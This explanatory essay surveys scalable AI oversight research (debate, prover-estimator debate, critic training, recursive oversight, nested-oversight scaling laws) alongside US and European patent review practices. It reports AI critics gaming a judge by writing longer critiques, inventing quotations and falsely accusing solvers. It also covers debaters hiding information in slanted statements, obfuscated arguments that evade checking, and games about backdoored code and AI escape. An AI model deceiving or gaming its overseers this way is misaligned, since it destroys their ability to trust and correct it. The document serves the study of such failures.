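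Debate can settle very large questions by repeatedly narrowing the disagreement. Suppose a system claims there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. It must also say how many lie in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent chooses which half to pursue. After about 20 halvings, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a short proof.

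A debate about the vehicle example from the patent office's training course could work the same way. The challenger says the claim to a heated steering wheel is obvious from the publication on the 1957 convertible and the SUV document. The defender accepts that the two documents show all the parts, but says the old car could not power the heater. Suppose the challenger then quotes 60 watts for the heater and 360 watts for the car's generator, and the defender points to a page showing that the lights and ignition already use 340 of those watts. The judge can check that page in a few minutes, without searching or reading either document in full.

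The judge takes everything else on trust. If the convertible in the publication had a metal roof and the defender missed it, the judge will miss it too. Some disputes also can't be settled by checking a fact on a page. In the hose clamp case, the dispute was over whether someone fastening a hose clamp would look at garment fasteners. A debate would have brought the judge to that question faster, but the judge would still have had to decide it themselves.

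### What has to be true for honesty to win

Debate assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that lies gives its opponent an easy win, and training should push both sides toward honesty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two doubts that researchers are still working on. The assumption might fail outside subjects where facts are easy to check, and human judges might decide badly if the debaters are much better than them at persuasion and deception.

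In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. Debaters could not fake a pixel, so the experiment tested selective evidence but not false statements.

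The result also depended on the liar choosing a wrong digit in advance. With four pixels, the honest side won 85.2 percent of the time under that rule, but only 59.7 percent if the liar could change its answer. Patent applicants may likewise rewrite their claims after a rejection.

The early theory also assumed that the honest side had enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest system can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. In exchange, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. For a code change, that would mean documenting why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long even for an AI system to produce. Researchers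 therefore still want debates that explore only a small part of the argument, but these have a serious weakness.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument so complicated that the opponent could not locate its fatal error. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

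*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. The example is a 600-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest system says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten assertions is false, but not which. Whichever range it challenges, the dishonest system divides that range into ten again. The opponent would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to reach the smaller factor. Both systems know that the argument is wrong, but the judge sees only that the opponent cannot locate the error.

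A dispute about obviousness can go the same way when there are many documents. Fifty documents form 1,225 pairs. A system arguing for a patent could sort these into 35 groups of 35 and assert that no group contains an obvious combination. Suppose the opponent has good reason to think the claim is obvious, because three companies released the same invention within a few months of each other. If only one pair proves it and the opponent must challenge a group at random, it has about a 3 percent chance of choosing the group that contains that pair. The examiners in Lei and Wright's study, who recognized weak applications but granted them anyway, may often have been in this position.

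The patent case is easier in one respect, because someone could eventually check every pair, whereas no one could find the secret factors in any practical amount of time. At ten minutes each, checking all the pairs would take about 204 hours, ten times what an examiner gets for the whole application.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller assertions, but the other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover must then pick an estimate to dispute and label it too high or too low. It breaks the assertion behind that estimate down further, and the process repeats until the last round, where a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains points when it is right about the direction of an error and loses points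 when it is wrong, with larger errors counting for more.

In the patent example, the estimator can claim that exactly one of the 35 groups contains an obvious combination and that each group is equally likely to contain it, which gives each group about a 97 percent chance of being clean. A dishonest prover that cannot locate the obvious combination will probably choose a clean group. The estimate there is off by only 3 percentage points, so the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator can still reject the argument as a whole, and it wins if neither side can find the flaw.

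The guarantee has two parts. An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average score low while using only moderately more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only if its argument is stable and it can answer every question the argument raises.

Stability means that small doubts about the parts of an argument add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. If the chance that each smaller assertion is wrong is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ·ε. Suppose someone argues that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because ten risks of 1 percent can add up to 10 percent.

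A high ρ makes the protocol expensive. If the argument has d levels below the original question, an honest prover can count on a score of only:

1 / ρ^(d+1)

With three levels, this is 1/256 for a ρ of 4 and 1/10,000 for a ρ of 10. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that, or honest and dishonest provers will be indistinguishable in training. The upper limit on the estimator's work also grows more than eightfold with each assertion added per level, so the prover must split its argument into only a few parts at a time. These are worst-case figures, and real systems might need much less.

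Good patents would do badly under this protocol. One obvious pair out of 1,225 is enough to defeat a claim, so the argument for granting it needs all 35 groups to be free of obvious pairs and has a ρ of 35. If the designers set the rewards for less fragile arguments, an estimator could give every group a 3 percent chance of containing an obvious pair, conclude that at least one group probably does, and win against a good claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such false rejections for the sake of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true but fragile arguments from false ones.

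The first version of the theory's main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Experiments up to 2024

Most early experiments used reading comprehension. As *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge verified quotations, and a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

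Parrish and others found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help judges. Michael and others reported in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 debated. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that many mistakes in consultancy came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and others got good results with AI debaters in 2024, especially after making them more persuasive. But in a study by Kenton and others the same year, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the judge could see all the information.

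Much of the early benefit therefore seems to have come from debaters showing the judge evidence the judge could not otherwise see. This is less impressive as a test of reasoning, but it resembles patent challenges, where rivals usually win with documents the examiner did not have.

Researchers also criticized these experiments for making consultancy look worse than it is by often assigning the consultant a wrong answer to defend. An AI system that answers a question normally argues for what it thinks is right. This criticism applies less to patents, because an applicant argues for the patent whether or not the invention deserves one.

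### A critic for each answer

Elasky and colleagues removed both features by showing the judge the full problem and the proposed answer, and by not making any model defend an answer it would not have chosen. In debate, one model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. In consultancy, the same model argued without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known correct answers, and the judge was weaker than the debaters in each of five pairings.

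The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. The last column shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
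| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate these two causes from general ability. The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions, so the size of the benefit also depends on how the instructions are worded.

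Debate mainly reduced false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings, while false rejections hardly changed. Adding a second consultant on the programming problems did not have the same effect, so the judge seems to have needed an independent check rather than more explanation. The critic's first statement accounted for the whole improvement, and later rebuttals added nothing. This suits a judge with little time, because one short critique is quick to read.

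### Training with a critic

Elasky and colleagues measured how well judges labeled answers, but not what happens when a model learns from such labels. Kenton and colleagues tested that on competition-style mathematics. A single Gemini model learned to play both solver and critic, and a weaker model voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic got the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

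Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell without a critic, but reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level with one. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who lacks the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

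Accuracy stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through training, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why. The judge may be part of the reason. In a separate test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained with the correct answers, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge, even when arguing for the truth. Playing both parts may also have held the model back.

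The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favored length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. The developers had also instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, since it received no reward for agreeing.

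In one variation, which comes close to an overseer with no time, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached when the solver could not reply.

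Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win and so probably made fewer false accusations that needed an answer. Rebuttals therefore seem worth the extra reading time once critics have learned to fool a hurried judge.

### Human judges and AI judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people would judge arguments by what they already believed, and cited conflicting studies on whether time pressure makes this worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs, using 507 people and little-known scientific and technical subjects such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about their subject. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude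 Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028) and did not really change after a consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started lower, though, which left more room to improve, and the final scores differ by only nine points. That difference could be chance, because the groups were small (about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, inferred from the percentages). Debate seems to have helped people give up false beliefs, but it did not make them reliable judges, since 57.6 percent is not clearly better than tossing a coin.

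Two simple measures did better. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when several people judged separately and the researchers weighted their votes by confidence. Judges who were at least 75 percent confident after the exchange were right 74 percent of the time, so a developer could accept those verdicts and send the rest to someone with more time.

Results for AI judges were mixed, although the paper's title suggests they were uniformly bad. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had fewer errors to correct.

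When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. Developers who use AI judges should therefore mix models, or at least collect the judges' votes before they discuss the case.

### When the judge makes mistakes while checking

Debate theory mostly assumes that the judge handles the last small step correctly, but a tired or hurried human judge sometimes won't. Zhang and colleagues worked out how such mistakes affect consultancy when the judge can question the AI system. In their setup, the judge runs a series of checks, accepts the answer after enough passes, and rejects it at the first failure or if time runs out first.

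Suppose a false answer passes a correctly performed check with probability q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability c. The chance that a false answer passes the check is then at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

The table applies this to a check that catches a false answer half the time, with enough checks to keep false acceptance below 5 percent. It assumes that the AI system always supplies the information the person asks for.

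| Checks performed correctly | Checks needed | Chance of accepting a false answer (at most) | Chance of accepting a true answer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 80% | 6 | 4.7% | 26% |

Careless checking hardly changes the number of checks, but it can cause many true answers to be rejected, because one check wrongly marked as failed is enough to reject an answer. Hurried patent examiners, who must grant a patent unless they find grounds to refuse it, more often make the opposite error of granting patents they should have refused.

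The method works only if the AI system cannot steer the checks. Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing them at random from a list that the person writes before the conversation starts. Even then, rare flaws take a long time to rule out. If one of 100 requirements in a conference schedule fails, a person who checks one at random each time must see 299 checks pass before the chance of accepting the flawed schedule falls below 5 percent.

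Splitting a hard check into easier ones can help under some conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' example, one complete check of a calculation would accept a false result up to 6.2 percent of the time, while five small checks would lower this limit to 3.3 percent. But when they assumed that the complete check was half as demanding, it met their targets too. The example doesn't show that splitting helps in practice, because they made up the figures for mental effort and no people took part in their simulations.

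### Honest evidence that still misleads

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that several honest arguments may win the same debate, which lets a system choose the one that serves another purpose. Suppose five old patents each defeat a claim, and a system cites the one owned by a particular company. If it made the same choice in hundreds of cases, it would win every debate fairly, but examiners would get an exaggerated idea of how much that company had invented.

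Holland and colleagues analyzed a mathematical model of a debate in which the opponent can challenge inaccurate statements. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, so a system can slant each statement slightly without losing the debate. These slants can carry hidden information, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the opponent also look for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which reduces how much information can be hidden but makes more work for the judge.

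This problem matters little if the developer uses only the verdict, for example as a training reward, but it matters more if people read the debates to form their own opinions on research or policy. Those readers would need to know what both systems left out, and a system whose only goal is to win has no reason to tell them.

### Cooperation instead of argument

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to reward systems for persuading a judge. They asked two models to work out together why they disagreed, and let either one adopt the other's answer. They tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models had started with different answers, one of them correct. The judges were much weaker models.

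| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

Weak judges did worse with debate than when they read two separate explanations, which is a reason for caution about using debate with such judges. Oversight had little to do with the success of cooperation, in which the two models gave the judge a joint answer. The models agreed at least 96 percent of the time, and one of the judges accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than cooperation did. With stronger judges, debate came out ahead by about three points.

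Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both models agree on a wrong answer. Two AI systems rewarded for agreeing could leave a wrong answer unchallenged, just as a patent owner and a rival can settle their dispute and leave a bad patent in force. Cooperation seems useful for clearing up honest confusion before a debate, provided the developer still sends some of the agreed answers to a critic that has a reason to attack them.

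### The opponent and the default verdict

The experiments suggest that hearing only one side, as patent examiners usually do, makes judges too ready to agree. An assigned AI opponent would supply the other side in every case, but it may share the blind spots of the system it criticizes. Kenton and colleagues used the same model for both sides, and the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments erred mostly by agreeing with wrong answers rather than inventing flaws.

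A copy of an AI system should be better at exposing the system's lies than at finding its honest mistakes. If the system knowingly hides a flaw, a copy with the same information can probably find it and has a reason to point it out. But the copy will often miss flaws that the system itself overlooked. Using a model from another developer as the opponent helps somewhat, as does giving the opponent its own search tools.

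Even with a good opponent, some debates are unresolved when time runs out, and somebody has to decide whether to accept those answers. Suppose a developer holds debates on 1,000 answers, 400 of them flawed, and a fifth of the debates are unresolved, for flawed and good answers alike. Accepting the unresolved answers lets through 80 flawed ones, while rejecting them discards 120 good ones.

The rule also changes how the systems argue. If unresolved answers count as accepted, a system with a flawed answer gains by making the debate hard to follow. If this left half of the debates about flawed answers unresolved, 200 flawed answers would be accepted. US patent law has this default, which is one reason late rewrites and long document lists can help applicants. Under prover-estimator debate and Zhang and colleagues' method, unresolved answers count as rejected, so confusion does not help a false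 answer. But a critic can then win by raising too many objections to a good answer for the judge to resolve, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic did before they limited how much it could write.

Declaring a draw may weaken training, although it seems fairer. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding a system if it can show that a question cannot be settled in the time available. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, training with debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

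A developer could instead borrow the two steps of patent law and change the second. The critic would first have to name a specific flaw that the judge can check, so vague objections would fail, however many it raised. Unlike a patent examiner, the critic would not have to prove the whole case. The system that gave the answer would then have to address the objection, and an unresolved objection would count against the answer. Some critics would still invent specific flaws that take too long to disprove. The developer could thoroughly review a random sample of unresolved debates to see how often this happens, and penalize whichever side caused the confusion.

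## Recursive oversight and layers of review

Even in a debate, one judge has to decide the whole case. Recursive oversight divides that decision among several assisted overseers. AI researchers have mostly studied this approach in theory or on small problems, while the patent office has used layers of review for decades.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. A person receives a question, thinks of a smaller question that would help answer it, and gives that to a copy of the AI system. The person reads the reply, asks another small question, and writes a final answer after a fixed number of questions. The system then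 learns to predict the answers that the person and the copies reach together.

At first the copies reply at random, so the person can answer only the easiest questions, and the system learns to answer those. With the system's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, which the system learns next. If all goes well, the system ends up approximating a very large team. With three small questions per answer and ten rounds of training, that team would have nearly 90,000 people, each handling one piece of the question.

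The person decides what to ask and how to combine the answers, and relies on the earlier training instead of having each small answer checked separately. A second model learns to imitate those decisions, so the person has to make fewer of them.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the system had to find where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. A question about 16 shuffles can be split into two questions about eight. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions.

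But a short program split the questions, and every question could be split cleanly. The experiments don't show whether people can do the same with real problems. Parts of patent examination would split well, since an assistant could check each of 50 documents for a heated steering wheel. The question of whether a technician would have combined two of the documents is harder to split, because someone has to consider both at once.

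### Training assistants to help with evaluation

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modeling, which splits up the evaluation of an answer. The developer first trains an assistant on a task simple enough for people to rate. The assistant then helps people rate a second system on a harder task, the second system helps them rate a third, and so on.

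Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant to do it by rating its work directly.

The method depends on evaluation being easier than doing the task. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it, unless the system also has to explain its answer. A patent decision is close to a yes-or-no answer, which is partly why an examiner's written reasons matter to anyone checking it.

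The list of things to evaluate also has to be complete. If nobody checks whether the novel copies another book, training won't discourage copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the list and another look for gaps.

They left open whether mistakes accumulate from one assistant to the next. Suppose each new assistant adds two percentage points of error. If it also inherits half of its predecessor's error, the total never exceeds 4 percent. If it increases the inherited error by a fifth, the total reaches 52 percent after ten assistants. The training therefore has to reduce inherited errors at each step, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

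*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that splits up its own reasoning and discards its working on each subtask once it has an answer. This keeps faulty reasoning in one subtask from carrying over into the others. A wrong answer still gets passed to the level above, though, and an overseer who sees only that answer has less to check.

Splitting a task can also make answers much less accurate. *DAR* (2026) compared models answering questions about rules directly with the same models acting as supervisors that delegated to copies of themselves. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 86 to 13 percent on airline rules and from 69 to 11 percent on a task with numerical answers. On yes-or-no questions its accuracy hardly changed, and one other model improved by 11 points. The experiment used a single software setup with a cap on delegation, and the models had not been trained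 to delegate, so the drops may be due more to that setup than to splitting in general. They are still a reason to test a split before relying on it.

As of October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026), so evidence on layered review at full scale has to come from elsewhere.

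### The patent office's layers

| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Primary examiner | Every decision by a junior examiner, before it goes out |
| Supervisor | At least two office actions per examiner each quarter, about 6 percent of the total |
| Independent quality auditors | A random 1 percent of finished office actions |
| The auditors' managers | Finished audits that the managers choose |

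Only the first layer of review covers all of an examiner's work, and it applies only to junior examiners. Primary examiners handle most of the work, and review of what they do depends mainly on the sample their supervisor checks.

### Failing every review and passing

To rate an examiner at grade GS-12 or above, the office calculates an error rate. This is the number of reviews in which the supervisor found a clear error, divided by the number of office actions the examiner issued that year, including those nobody reviewed.

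GAO worked out the result for an examiner who issues 140 actions, about the average, and gets the minimum of eight reviews. If the supervisor finds a clear error in all eight, the error rate is 8 divided by 140, or 5.7 percent. The limit for a "fully successful" rating is 6.49 percent, so the examiner passes. It would take ten reviews with clear errors to exceed the limit, and fewer than a fifth of examiners get ten reviews in a year.

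Dividing by the eight actions that the supervisor read would give an error rate of 100 percent. The office's formula in effect treats every unread action as correct. It also favors speed, because an examiner with errors in all eight reviews would fail with 123 actions issued but pass with 124.

Other rules lower the figure further. Supervisors can review any finished action they choose, and one examiner told GAO that their supervisor lets them pick, so they take more care over the actions they plan to submit. Supervisors can also leave an error out of the rating and coach the examiner instead. Officials who had experience with these reviews said supervisors usually do this the first time or two. An action with five clear errors also counts the same as an action with one.

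Suppose 42 of an examiner's 140 actions contain a clear error, which is 30 percent. Eight random reviews would find 2.4 of them on average. If the supervisor excuses half of those, the remaining 1.2 errors are divided by all 140 actions, and the official error rate is about 0.9 percent.

Coaching is often better for the examiner than a penalty, but the supervisor could still record every error and decide separately how to respond. Even with every error recorded, eight reviews are too few to judge one examiner. If an examiner makes errors in 20 percent of actions, there is a 17 percent chance that eight random reviews will find none.

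In fiscal year 2023, about 84 percent of patent examiners received one of the top two quality ratings, "outstanding" or "commendable". The Commerce Department's guidance describes outstanding work as rare and commendable work as unusually good. The patent office had made both ratings easier to get in fiscal year 2022 by raising the error rates it allows.

### Who checks the auditors

The independent auditors avoid most of these problems because they work from a random list. The weakness is in the managers' review of their audits. When managers changed a result, they nearly always changed it from a fail to a pass. GAO's account suggests that this follows from how the office set up the checks.

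Once the auditors have shared a review with the examiner's technology center, managers can withdraw a criticism but generally cannot add one. Managers look for auditors whose results differ from the norm, but since most audits find no fault, an unusually harsh auditor is easier to spot than an unusually lenient one. Technology centers can ask for a second look, but they have little reason to report an error that the auditors missed, because their own compliance figures would get worse. Managers' bonuses also depend on these figures.

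Correcting mistakes in only one direction can make a statistic less accurate even if every correction is right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 office actions are flawed, and auditors catch 80 of them, miss 20, and wrongly criticize 20 good ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the reported compliance rate is 90 percent, which is correct. If managers then clear the 20 good actions, the reported rate rises to 92 percent, which is too high.

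The formal records contained no basis for 30 of the 41 changes to audits. Under the office's guidance, a panel of at least three managers should decide each change, but an official who had worked on changed audits had never heard of such panels. GAO recommended that managers also recheck audits that found no fault, and the office agreed. In November 2025, GAO still listed this and its seven other recommendations as open.

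### Good parts and a bad whole

The patent office has a compliance goal for each of the four legal tests but none for meeting all four at once. In fiscal year 2023, compliance with the separate tests ranged from 92 to 98 percent, but 84 percent of office actions complied with all four. One inventors' group asked GAO how the office could report nearly 95 percent compliance when judges were overturning so many patents. Part of the answer is that each separate rate counts errors on only one test, so it understates the share of office actions with an error on at least one of the four.

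If errors on the four tests were independent, the joint rate would be the product of the four separate rates. GAO's text gives only their range, so the product could be as low as 76 percent (three tests at 92 and one at 98) or as high as 87 percent (one test at 92 and three at 98). The actual joint rate of 84 percent is consistent with independence but does not establish it. It does rule out the same few bad actions failing every test, because the joint rate would then be 92 percent. At least half of the faulty actions must have passed the test with the lowest score.

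According to the USPTO, auditors look for a proper decision on every pending claim under each of the four tests, which makes 80 decisions for an application with 20 claims. If errors were independent, examiners would have to get 99.8 percent of those decisions right for 84 percent of actions to comply. But one missed document can affect many claims, so errors cluster and the true accuracy per decision is probably lower.

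The same arithmetic applies when an overseer judges AI outputs piece by piece. The table shows how often a whole output has no errors if its parts fail independently.

| Number of parts | Each part 98% reliable | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |

A developer could truthfully report that 99 percent of the checked parts were sound even if most of the finished outputs contain a mistake. How much this matters depends on the work, since a single security hole can spoil a program but a long report may still be useful with one wrong date.

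An output can also be wrong even when each of its parts is right. Two pieces of code may each pass review even though one measures distance in miles and the other in kilometers. No reviewer assigned to a single piece would notice the mismatch, so someone also has to check a sample of outputs from beginning to end.

### A second pair of eyes

In March 2000, after widespread criticism of patents on ways of doing business, the patent office added a second reviewer for every business-method application that an examiner wanted to allow. Orozco (2012), in *Administrative Patent Levers*, reports that the review took about an hour and was meant to flag problems quickly for the examiner or supervisor. The office's quality reviewers reopened none of the allowed applications in fiscal year 2001 and one in 2002.

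The grant rate for business methods fell from 45 percent in 2001 to 20 percent by mid-2007. Orozco is cautious about the cause because the patent office made other changes in the same initiative. It required examiners to search a long list of databases, planned to bring in industry specialists, and audited more of the applications it allowed.

Patently-O (2005), a patent law blog, reports that the office allowed only 283 business-method applications in 2004, or 11 percent, while the backlog grew to more than 19,000. By 2005 the office had weakened the second review, making it a meeting at which the examiner explained the reasons for allowance to a primary examiner and a supervisor. Patently-O projected more than 700 allowances that year and suggested that the new procedure might partly explain the increase.

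An extra hour of review should not catch enough errors to explain such a large effect. In the simple search model used throughout, one more hour finds about 10 percent of the remaining flaws. Examiners probably became more reluctant to allow applications because they knew a second reviewer would question every allowance. That reviewer did not look at rejections, so rejecting was the safer choice.

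Some of those rejections may have been mistakes. Allison and Tiller, in *The Business Method Patent Myth*, compared internet business-method patents issued through 1999 with patents in general and argued that critics had singled them out without empirical support. The National Academy of Sciences responded that examiners might still be missing common business practices that nobody had written down. A second reviewer with an hour for the review would also have missed most of those practices.

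The office extended the second review to all technologies in May 2005. According to office figures in Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice*, the error rate among allowed applications fell from 5.3 percent in fiscal year 2004 to 4.6 percent in 2005 and kept falling for three more years. The first drop is about 13 percent, much closer to what an extra hour should achieve, but the wider program covered only the last few months of fiscal year 2005.

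The office considered such reviews too labor-intensive to sustain for long. Spending an hour on each of the 365,000 patents now granted each year would cost about $35 million, roughly a twentieth of the cost of doubling every examiner's time. That seems reasonable for a layer of review that also makes examiners more careful, provided someone reviews rejections too.

A second reviewer can also make it unclear who is responsible. In 2014 the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision made many software inventions ineligible for patents, and second reviews returned. PLI's *Alice Experts and the Return of Second Pair of Eyes* warns applicants that an "Alice expert" in the art unit may make the real decision, even if the examiner is a primary examiner. It advises them to include that expert in the interview. Otherwise the applicant may resolve every objection with someone who cannot approve the application.

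### Panels of three

Under the European Patent Convention, a division of three technically qualified examiners at the European Patent Office decides whether to grant a patent on each application. One of the three normally does most of the work before the division decides.

If three examiners each decide wrongly 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 10 percent of the time. If two of them always follow the one who did the work, the vote is wrong 20 percent of the time, as with a single examiner. A real panel's error rate probably falls between these two figures.

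In the simple model, three examiners who divide 20 hours among them find the same number of flaws as one examiner with 20 hours. In practice they may find fewer, since all three have to read the application. To find more flaws than a single examiner, a panel therefore needs more total time or members who notice different things. The European office spends more on each application than the US office does, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the panel.

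### When the overseer is weaker

Patent reviewers usually know at least as much as the people they review, but in AI oversight a weaker system may have to check a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often such oversight would succeed, using four games in which one AI model plays an overseer and another tries to defeat it.

They rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer has score G in a game and its opponent has score H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

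1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues measured how each model's score in a game rises with its general ability, as rated by a public chatbot ranking.

They then calculated how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. The table gives the results when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

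| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the final system gets stronger. Debate's rate of 51.7 percent is by far the highest, but it is hardly better than having no oversight, because a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

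The number of steps matters less than whether the game favors the overseer. The next table applies their formula to the same 400-point gap, assuming both roles improve equally with general ability. An advantage of 200 means the overseer's game score is 200 points higher than the opponent's when the two have equal general ability.

| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
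| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Without an advantage, each extra step is another chance to fail. Extra steps help more when the gap is large and the overseer has a good advantage. With a gap of 800 and an advantage of 600, four steps raise the chance of success from 24 to 68 percent, but oversight still fails about one time in three.

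Ability did not help both sides equally in the real games. In debate, better models were better judges but did not win more often as debaters. In the code game, greater ability helped attackers much more than overseers. Better models' backdoors were no harder to spot, but more of them worked.

These percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues observed only single steps and calculated the results for chains from them, treating the steps as independent. A real chain could do worse if one overseer misses a flaw and passes it on to the next. The models were also instructed to act deceptively, and few real tasks resemble a game of Mafia.

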